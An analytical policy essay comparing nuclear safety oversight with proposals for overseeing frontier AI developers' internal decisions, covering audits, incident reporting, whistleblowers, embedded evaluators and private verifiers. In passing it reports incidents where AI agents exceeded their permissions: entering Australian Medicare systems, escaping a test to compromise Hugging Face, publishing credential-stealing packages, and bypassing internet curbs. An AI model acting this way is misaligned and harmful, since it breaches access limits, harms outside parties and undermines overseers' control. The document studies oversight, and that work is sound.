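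ONR sent specialists in faults, human factors, control systems, and mechanical and civil engineering, who rechecked selectively. The faults specialist concentrated on the risk of an accidental nuclear chain reaction, and particularly on anything new since earlier dockings. A crane could collapse if its load caught on a ledge while the rope was still running out, and the control systems specialist examined a new computer-based device that protects against this. The specialist asked what would happen if the company replaced the device with one running different software, because the claim that it was reliable rested on experience with the existing version. (AI developers have a similar problem when they update a model after testing it.) ONR recommended that the company write a procedure for such replacements but did not make it wait for the procedure before going ahead.

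ONR also asked the environmental and defence nuclear regulators whether they objected, and neither did. Its inspectors were still checking training and operating instructions in January 2025, almost ten months after the committee met. The official in charge then recommended that ONR issue Licence Instrument 569, agreeing to the work, and keep monitoring the remaining shortfalls. ONR did not hold a copy of the safety case, which belonged to the company. The decision to start work was also the company's.

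The procedure ran smoothly in this case, so we can learn little from it about whether the committee could have stopped a bad proposal. At the time, in early 2025, ONR was giving the operator more than routine attention, although it had seen evidence of improved leadership and decision-making.

### When management rejects the committee's advice

If the Devonport committee had advised that the new crane protection was inadequate and managers had disagreed, Condition 13 would have required the company to tell ONR as soon as practicable that it intended to reject the advice, and why. Under ONR's guidance, the company would also have had to record its reasons in the minutes of the board or management meeting and explain them to the committee's chair. ONR also expects a company's incident-reporting system to cover such notices.

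Condition 13 doesn't forbid the company from going ahead against the committee's advice. But at Devonport, ONR would have heard of the dispute before agreeing to the work, and could have refused. For a change that didn't need permission, ONR could still have used condition 22 to direct the company to halt the change, or condition 31 to direct it to shut down the operation. The committee's advice therefore matters to managers mostly because it may bring in ONR, which can stop them.

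ONR defines advice as something that could lead to a significant harm to nuclear safety, or a breach of the licence, if the company ignored it. The company need not report rejecting a lesser point, which leaves a gap. A timid chair could spare the company an awkward notice by recording a serious worry as a lesser point. ONR would still receive the minutes, but an inspector would have to spot the worry among everything else. Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies reject advice, because the notices go to ONR and not to the public.

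### Internal audit at an AI developer

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what auditors inside an AI developer might do. AI companies already pay outside organisations to test particular models for particular dangers. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of anyone checking whether a developer's governance works as a whole or whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Outside checks also mostly miss the use of models inside the company before release. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance, but lets the companies decide how to design it.

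An audit of a decision on internal use could look at the model, the systems around it or the decision. Auditors might check whether the tests for dangerous abilities were valid, whether access controls and monitoring would catch the model misbehaving, or whether the right people decided with the right information. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence, but it costs the most and the findings go out of date fastest. Auditing the decision costs less and the findings last longer, but auditors may miss technical failures. Equifax, an American credit agency, had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents in 2017, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that it had failed to patch.

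Timing is a serious problem for audits. Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year, but major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, according to a figure from the research group Epoch AI cited by Gomez and colleagues. An annual audit might therefore examine a decision about a model that the company had already replaced three times. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, around half the gap between models. Automated checks can run continuously on access logs and similar records, but someone must also audit those checks.

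Auditors also need access to sensitive material. If they see only policies and procedures, they can judge whether the controls look sensible but not whether staff follow them. If they can't see technical records, they can say almost nothing about the model. Yet each additional person with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, increases the risk of theft. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists, with the most sensitive material withheld from them where necessary. They also suggest limiting how much auditors can see and for how long. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked under those limits when OpenAI let it inspect the written reasoning of two of its models.

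This is a careful design based on practice in other industries, but it isn't evidence that internal audit has worked at an AI developer. The auditors would report to the company's board, and a regulator would learn of their findings only if the law entitled it to the reports. An auditor who found that the company had skipped tests could not make the head of research wait.

### Protecting the people who object

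A safety officer who can be fired for saying no has less power than her formal role implies. Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, looked for a remedy in the protections that American law gives some government agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The bank also funds itself with the interest on its securities. These protections make it hard for the president to force the bank to overheat the economy before an election.

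Caputo proposed similar protections for OpenAI's preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group. The board would ratify appointments instead of merely being consulted, members would be protected against removal, and a fund independent of the company's growth would pay for their work. Members of the advisory group rotated every year, which also left them little time to gain experience. Caputo admits that all this would slow the company down and cost money it could spend on useful products, and he thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

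OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt that the board could guarantee these protections. In November 2023 its directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days he was reinstated and the board was being replaced. A fixed term offers little protection if the board that granted it can be replaced that quickly. By October 2024, according to Caputo, almost half of the company's safety researchers had left.

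The Federal Reserve's protections come from a statute, which the president can't repeal alone. A company can change protections written into its own policy unless a regulator approves the policy and the company needs permission to change it. The British licence imposes these requirements on the safety committee's terms of reference. ONR can have an unsuitable member removed, but condition 13 contains no rule against the company removing a member it finds inconvenient. An AI regulator could copy the licence and add Caputo's protection against removal, perhaps with a duty to explain any dismissal to the regulator in advance.

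### The White House Accord and a model kept back

In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

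The accord therefore names several of the right bodies but gives officials no legal power over them. A company could set up a committee, ignore its advice and later abolish it, and the accord would give a court no power to stop it. The committee might gain some legal force in California if the company described it in its safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding until the company rewrites it.

The day before the signing, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the kind of decision these bodies are supposed to produce. If the account is right, a company under heavy commercial pressure held back a product because of its own test results, although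 no public law required it to.

Outsiders can confirm whether the model goes on sale, but not much else. They can't check how often it exceeded its limits, what failure rate OpenAI would have accepted, or whether the safety staff had to fight for the decision. They also can't rule out other motives. If ARI is right that the administration was already preventing some releases, officials may have had a part in this decision.

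A company can also shelve a model's public release and keep using the model itself. OpenAI had said a few days earlier that it was pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Outsiders could not verify whether the pause covered GPT-6.1 Astra, or when it would end. At a British nuclear site, the regulator could have read the safety committee's minutes within two weeks of its meeting and asked to see the documents the committee had considered.

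### Whether such bodies are merely decorative

A sceptic might say that the company picks the committee, pays it and can ignore it, and that the committee's real function is to make risky decisions look careful. ONR partly accepts this. It tells inspectors that complying with condition 13 does not guarantee an effective committee. It also expects companies to review their committees' performance and lets inspectors sit in on meetings.

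If engineers can use a model while its safety is still in dispute, the safety staff have lost by the time anyone hears them. Keeping the model switched off until the dispute is over gives the head of research a reason to answer their concerns properly. A law could therefore make an objection from the safety team delay internal use for a fixed period, and require anyone who overrules the objection to send the regulator a signed explanation before the model goes into use. The time limit matters because a safety team that could delay a model forever would in effect be making the company's decisions.

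It should also be hard for a company to weaken the body quietly. A company that can't abolish its safety committee might understaff it or move its best people elsewhere, so a regulator needs a rule like condition 36 as well as one like condition 13. But requiring approval creates work and delay. The changes to the Hinkley Point C committee's terms were mostly new job titles and minor rewording, yet ONR published its assessment about nine months after the company asked. In it, ONR pointed out an outdated title and a missing footnote. AI companies reorganise far more often than power stations do. ONR limits the burden by approving only a short set of terms, and companies may change the detailed procedures beneath them without asking, as long as the two don't conflict.

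If a committee never objects, the proposals it reviews may all be good, or its members may have learnt what management wants to hear. Reports of the kind Parker proposed would help to distinguish these cases, but somebody outside the company must still be able to tell a sound objection from a weak one. ONR needed five kinds of specialist to examine one change at Devonport. An AI regulator without comparable expertise could be told promptly of every overruled objection and still not know which ones to act on.

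## What the regulator sees: disclosures, incident reports and examiners

Officials must learn that managers overruled an objection before they can judge whether the decision was right. Suppose again that a developer's safety staff wanted two more weeks of tests and the head of research put the model into use anyway. The regulator might learn of this from the company's published documents, a confidential filing, an incident report, an employee, a test of the model, or an examiner working in the building. An examiner would normally learn far more than a reader of published documents, but would cost more and intrude more on the company.

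### What companies publish and what they file in confidence

The regulator can learn from a published safety framework what the company promised to do before using a model internally, but not whether it kept the promise. The company chooses how much detail to include. It may publish test results only when it releases the model, perhaps months after its own engineers began using it, and may publish nothing about a model it never releases.

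California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Every three months, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as the National Law Review explains. The public cannot obtain these summaries through records requests, and only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may see them, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. This secrecy should make companies more candid. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* identifies a serious weakness. Developers only have to summarise the assessments they choose to carry out, so they can limit what the state learns by assessing less, and might have nothing to submit if the head of research skipped the tests.

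LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes replacing the summaries with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk, including risks from internal use. Each report would include any finding that a model had reached, or was likely to reach, a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a risk rose well above the level last reported, the company would have to tell the state within 24 hours.

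These reports would also cover automated AI research, in which AI models do part of the work of building new ones. The concern is that a model might eventually design its own successor without human input, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that AI was roughly doubling Anthropic's pace of development, according to Way Into AI's newsletter *What mattered · week 47* (2026). The newsletter also noted that most evidence on the subject still comes from the companies. A doubling of pace would make quarterly reports less timely, because as much would happen between them as used to happen in six months.

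In a November 2026 report prepared with advice from four outside experts, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Officials could compare the figure from quarter to quarter and ask about any jump, but they could not learn from it what the models had done or whether anyone had checked the work. Companies might also count differently, since even an engineer's use of a coding assistant arguably automates some of her research.

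None of this is law yet. Californian legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has revised her proposed FRONTIER Act to include recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

### Incident reports and their deadlines

A periodic filing depends on the company's assessment of a risk, while an incident report concerns something that has already gone wrong. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, according to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack.

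Few incidents trigger the duty to report. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The same is true of the theft of a model's weights, so a foreign government could steal them without the developer having to report it. Harm on the scale that the law calls catastrophic counts only once it has occurred. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if this demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI doubts that a developer could make that judgement with confidence.

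When an incident qualifies, the company has to give the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 doesn't authorise Cal OES to demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours, and California's November report proposes 48. A shorter deadline helps officials warn potential victims while an attack is still under way. But a company may know very little after two days, so early notice is most useful if officials can require a fuller account later.

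### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, was collecting Australian public health data. It got into three government websites and reached private files containing general data about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that OpenAI said the access was unintentional and that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

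OpenAI discovered the access in August. It told the government in September, in a message to a generic email inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, about a week before the formal notice.

The table applies each deadline to these events, assuming that OpenAI discovered the access on 31 August, the latest possible date, and that every law and proposal was in force.

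| Law or proposal | Time allowed | Report due by | Would the event have counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days (24 hours for imminent danger) | 15 September | Probably not |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 3 September | Probably not |
| California's November 2026 report | 48 hours | 2 September | Probably, depending on the wording |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date | Uncertain |
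| Australia's planned law | "Rapidly", still undefined | No fixed date | Almost certainly |

Since the notice came at least a week into September, it would have missed the 48-hour and 72-hour deadlines. It might have narrowly met California's 15-day deadline.

But SB 53 probably didn't require a report. Nobody was hurt, and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the direct consequences as minor. The agent got round safeguards, but OpenAI could reasonably have denied that the agent had deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The 24-hour rule wouldn't have applied either, because nobody's life was in danger. New York amended its law to track California's closely, so it probably wouldn't have required a report either.

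The outcome under California's new proposals would depend on how legislators define an incident. Governor Newsom's order commissioning the report asked for recommendations covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). LawAI's version would require a report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not harm results. That would probably cover the Medicare case, but the report would go to California's government. SB 53 lets the state share incident reports with the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but LawAI mentions no power to share them with a foreign government, so Australia might still have had to wait for OpenAI's email.

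The EU's position is less clear. Its AI Act defines a serious incident by results such as death, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts. The Act also may not apply to a model its developer has never put on the European market, and the agent in the Medicare case ran on a prototype still in training.

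OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July attack in which its agents escaped a test and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded the RubyGems software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Medicare case.

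Deadlines that run from discovery would also not have shortened the time between June and August, when OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. A company that monitors its agents badly discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. LawAI therefore wants developers to have a legal duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

### Australia's response

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare case and announced plans for mandatory safeguards and a new regulator. It has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested this was because of national security.

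Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the six planned obligations. Frontier companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, quickly notify the government of incidents, publish their safety frameworks, and respond to new standards as the technology changes. The existing AI Safety Institute would do the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and the new regulator would impose the penalties.

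The government hasn't yet defined a frontier company or a notifiable incident, set the size of the penalties, or said what "rapidly" means. It plans to put a bill before parliament in 2027.

The review also recommended that officials consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. This might make companies more careful, but it could also make them reluctant to report, because prosecutors might use a prompt and candid report as evidence. The government has agreed to explore limits on how officials can use a company's reports against it. LawAI describes a similar arrangement in aviation, where people who report incidents receive some protection from sanctions. An AI law would need to withhold that protection from a company that reported only after someone else had found the problem, or companies would have little reason to report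 quickly.

### Employees who report what the company leaves out

The quarterly summaries and incident reports might not reveal that the safety staff had asked for two more weeks, but an employee could tell the regulator that and how managers replied. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or breaches of the law. California's November report would extend this protection to contractors and former employees, who may know as much and risk less by reporting.

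An employee may report a problem the same day or years later, depending on when their worry outweighs their fear. The company can reduce such reports by limiting how many employees see the test results, or by making employees afraid to speak. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside safety evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but one of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A regulator that depends on whistleblowers may therefore receive the fewest reports from the companies where employees have the most reason to complain.

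### Government tests before release

Officials who can test a model themselves don't need to rely on anyone else's account of what it can do. President Trump set up a voluntary arrangement for this in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June. The order told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

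Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. They may also work with officials to choose those partners, which might include operators of critical infrastructure that need time to strengthen their defences. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

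An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, called the reduction "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also understood that the order would apply only to models that significantly advanced cyber capability, not to every new version.

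The order has gaps as a means of overseeing internal safety decisions. The company can decline to take part. The 30 days are tied to a planned release, and the company's engineers may have been using the model for months by then. A company that keeps a model for itself might never offer it for testing. The prototype behind the Medicare incident was still in training when the agent broke into the portal, well before such a test would normally have taken place.

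Tests also reveal more about a model than about its developer. They might show that a model is good at breaking into computers, but not that managers had overruled the safety staff or that the company would behave the same way with its next model.

### Wills's case for supervision

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written by Peter Wills for the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that governments should oversee these companies much as they oversee banks. Bank supervisors can read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at every level, examine new products before they go on sale, and require changes when they see something worrying. This access is part of their ordinary work and doesn't require a formal investigation.

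Wills would prohibit developers from certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power, unless they accepted supervision. Developers would begin by sending regular reports on their work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then ask for more information, observe internal meetings and find out how the company was using its own models. At first, supervisors might mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

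In the running example, an examiner could read the test record, ask the safety staff why they wanted two more weeks, and ask the head of research why the answer was no. She might learn of the dispute before the model went into use. The company could delay sending a document or coach its employees, but it would struggle to keep a false story consistent across test logs, minutes and private interviews.

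Because supervisors have so much discretion, Wills would use supervision only where it is necessary. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he sets three conditions: no other approach can achieve the regulator's objective, the objective matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve it. He concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions because no other form of regulation can reduce the risks without stifling innovation.

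He argues that fixed rules would soon be out of date because the field moves so fast, and that ordinary liability law may not cope with society-wide harm. A voluntary commitment leaves the company to judge the public interest by itself. Many of the gravest risks are still speculative, which makes strict rules premature, but the risks could become urgent quickly. In the meantime, supervisors could build expertise and watch for warning signs without restricting the companies much until they had a reason to.

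The Medicare case only partly supports the strong "no other form" claim. A clear duty to detect and promptly report such events would have dealt with much of the problem without officials in OpenAI's offices. But someone has to judge how well a company detects them, which is hard to do from outside. Supervision therefore seems most necessary for identifying what a company has failed to look for.

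The condition that supervision can work may also not be met. Access alone doesn't guarantee that it will work. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 even though its supervisors had already identified serious weaknesses.

Wills concedes that discretion has dangers. Officials may make arbitrary or biased decisions, and companies may not know how to comply. Supervisors may become too deferential to the industry, especially when it can offer them far higher salaries, or they may be overzealous and obstruct useful work. Their responsibilities may expand until they neglect the worst risks. The secrets they collect will attract hackers. He does not think any of these dangers defeats the case for supervision.

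The danger of arbitrary decisions may deserve more weight than Wills gives it, because AI companies can have political enemies. Senator Mark Warner warned that the administration might use even the voluntary testing under Trump's order to press companies to change their products for partisan reasons. An official with power to delay any release could apply much more pressure. Requiring supervisors to give written reasons, and letting a court review them, would help, though it would also slow the quick responses that Wills values.

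### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have promised to admit outsiders without waiting for a law. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic first named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work and already had a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. (Who should employ and pay the checkers is a large question in its own right.)

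The companies and the evaluators then disagreed about publication. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over the evaluators' reports, according to two people familiar with the talks, quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from firms it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve whole reports.

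On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had moved into its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customers' data or privileged exchanges with lawyers, and normally can't see the architecture of the models. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it may remove passages in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly that Anthropic has removed too much.

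In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi describes more limited agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

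Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. In thezvi's view, none of this meets Altman's promise of access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, are limited in whom they may talk to, and aren't assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The METR team at Anthropic appears much better placed to learn that someone had overruled the safety staff.

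Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The METR team has access similar to those examiners', but it can't order Anthropic to do anything, and no law requires Anthropic to let it stay. A regulator relying on METR's reports would see only the redacted public version unless the law entitled it to the full one.

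### Whether more reporting would produce knowledge

A sceptic might expect that companies would write longer reports with lawyers' help and officials would acknowledge receiving them, but nobody would understand the models any better. The Medicare case gives this view some support, because when OpenAI's notice finally arrived, it went to an inbox that nobody was watching closely. Access to more documents doesn't solve the problem either. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with its reading.

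The objection is persuasive against reports in which a company describes its own judgement, such as California's quarterly summaries, because the company can satisfy the law with vague prose. It is weaker against reports of observable events. Whether an agent entered a computer system without permission is a matter of fact, and an official who learns that one did can warn the system's owner.

Officials also learn more from a report if they can follow it up. LawAI would let Cal OES compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the systems involved with the help of outside experts. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. California could also send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness, which current law does not allow. A company that expected such follow-up would have a stronger reason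 to get its first report right.

Examiners don't need to read everything. British nuclear inspectors rechecked selected parts of the Devonport safety case, and an AI regulator could similarly choose a few internal-use decisions each quarter and trace each one from the first test to the final signature. If the company didn't know in advance which decisions the examiners would choose, it would have to keep honest records of all of them. Krell's objection would still apply to the decisions they didn't check, so they would need to check the highest-risk decisions every time and choose only from the rest at random. They would also need to be able to recognise a bad test. In November, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government where the people who could do that job were in its plan.

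## Who does the checking: government staff, licensed private verifiers, an industry body or insurers

A regulator with no staff who can recognise a bad test might let someone else do the checking, and several recent laws and proposals would give much of that work to private organisations. Suppose a developer's framework promises two weeks of testing before anyone uses a new model internally. A checker could ask whether the testers got their two weeks, or whether two weeks is enough. An outsider with access to the records can answer the first question fairly easily. Whether two weeks is enough depends on how much risk the public should bear, so it matters more who answers that question.

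### Compliance and adequacy

ARI's blueprint would let private verifiers check whether developers comply with a framework, but the government would judge whether the framework is adequate. ARI regards compliance as a technical finding against a fixed, published text. Findings on adequacy help decide what the next federal standards should require. ARI considers that a public policy question and would never delegate it, however good the verifiers became.

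The line is harder to draw in practice. If a developer promises "sufficient" testing in its framework, anyone checking compliance must decide what is sufficient. The regulator could limit the problem by rejecting frameworks with such vague promises, but checking would still require some judgement.

Checking also takes two kinds of work, testing models and examining how the company behaves. ARI points out that tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while an examination can show that the developer never ran the test. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), puts more weight on tests. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom staff member described verification as a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether the company kept its word. That approach requires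 someone to set the standard for passing.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a middle option, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). An independent evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's overall estimate of the risk. The evaluator would give an opinion on adequacy but would not make the decision. This could work well alongside ARI's plan, since officials would get expert criticism of a framework but would still have to decide for themselves.

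ARI sees no healthy market in verifiers today, so its plan has three phases:

- In phase one, the government carries out every examination.
- In phase two, the government and one accredited verifier, chosen by the developer, both examine each risk area.
- In phase three, two accredited verifiers examine each area, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government.

A risk area would move to the next phase only when a designated official certified, against fixed criteria, that enough accredited verifiers existed. Even in phase three, the government would do some of the examinations itself so that its staff kept their skills and could reproduce a verifier's work. The government would also impose every penalty. If no market for verifiers developed, phase one would continue.

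ARI expects the government to run short of examiners' time rather than competence. Checking each of five risk areas twice at five to ten frontier developers would take 50 to 100 examinations per cycle, and some would need repeating as new models appeared.

### Government examiners, and Ball's case against them

Government examiners have no client to please, and they work for the body that can act on what they find. ARI would recruit them under a national laboratory's special hiring and pay rules, and model the team that examines company practices on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks.

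Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies rather than models, but Ball does not want a central government agency to do it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025), which he wrote while a fellow at Fathom, starts from public choice economics, the study of the incentives of people who work in and around an agency. The best-known danger is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. This can happen without corruption, because officials who deal with the same companies every week, on technical questions the companies understand better, find it hard not to defer to them.

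Ball is more worried about other groups lobbying the agency. Advanced AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, universities, banks and media companies, which are among the most powerful interests in American politics. One regulator with authority over all frontier models would give them a single place to apply pressure. They might, for instance, ask it to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competed with the profession's own work. Ball accepts that these groups may argue for their interests, but he thinks elected legislators should settle such disputes openly, and that a supposedly technical agency would let them avoid doing so.

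He also questions why regulation should be a monopoly. People rarely trust a single supplier with other goods of similar value, but most writing on regulation assumes that only the government can supply it. If the only regulator is slow or mistaken, nobody can switch to a better one.

Government oversight also has practical problems. Overseeing AI will probably require using AI, and government agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Congress may also underfund the agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, has had bipartisan support for its work but still lacks the funding it needs and runs on outdated computer systems. Companies may also hesitate to share sensitive information with a government body that could use it against them, or pass it to another agency that would, and they might share more with a neutral private organisation.

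Ball concedes that the political dangers threaten any form of regulation. He also accepts that governments can hire experts, because the British and American AI safety institutes recruited well.

His argument about interest groups is strongest against an agency with a broad mandate. A statute would confine ARI's regulator to a short list of severe risks, so hospitals and law firms would have less to gain from lobbying it. Fees from developers could reduce the regulator's dependence on Congress. Companies might tell a private body more because they trust it, but this helps the public only if the body passes on the bad news, and companies might then trust it less. The point about technology is harder to answer, and is a good reason to let officials hire outside testers.

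Capture, however, is at least as strong an objection to private verifiers. If developers choose their own verifiers, competition pushes verifiers to please the developers they check.

### Licensed verifiers who compete for work

Ball credits the idea of competing private regulators to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, advocates argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency and that competition will keep their methods up to date.

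The government would still have to check whether a licensed regulator was achieving the outcomes. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, objects that officials would need to develop and run their own tests, duplicating the private regulators' work. ARI accepts this duplication as necessary to keep the government competent.

Under Ball's own version, private governance, developers could choose whether to take part. A developer that joined would have to meet a private body's heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed when a user misused its model could not sue the developer for damages. The government could authorise several bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking. If a body was lax, the government could withdraw its authorisation, and all its members would lose their protection. Each member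 would therefore want the body to be strict with the others. Thomas points out that this pressure weakens if some bodies have only a few members, which Ball's plan allows.

California's SB 813 originally resembled Ball's proposal, but the final law differs greatly from it. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the original bill would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model, unless the person suing proved otherwise. A June 2026 version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a more advanced one for judging whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. Legislators removed the presumption, the commission and both sets of standards before Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

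Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency will designate expert auditors as IVOs. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which probably means a court may count it in the company's favour. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. That rule prevents the crudest conflict of interest, but an IVO that wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient.

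Under a companion law, AB 1405, auditors must register with the state from January 2029 before they audit the controls that an AI developer needs to comply with Californian law. They may not review their own earlier work or accept an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them from seeking one only during the audit, as its history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows.

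Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom brought forward some of their deadlines. Mondaq reports that the agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by May 2027. Newsom also asked for advice on placing IVOs inside frontier companies.

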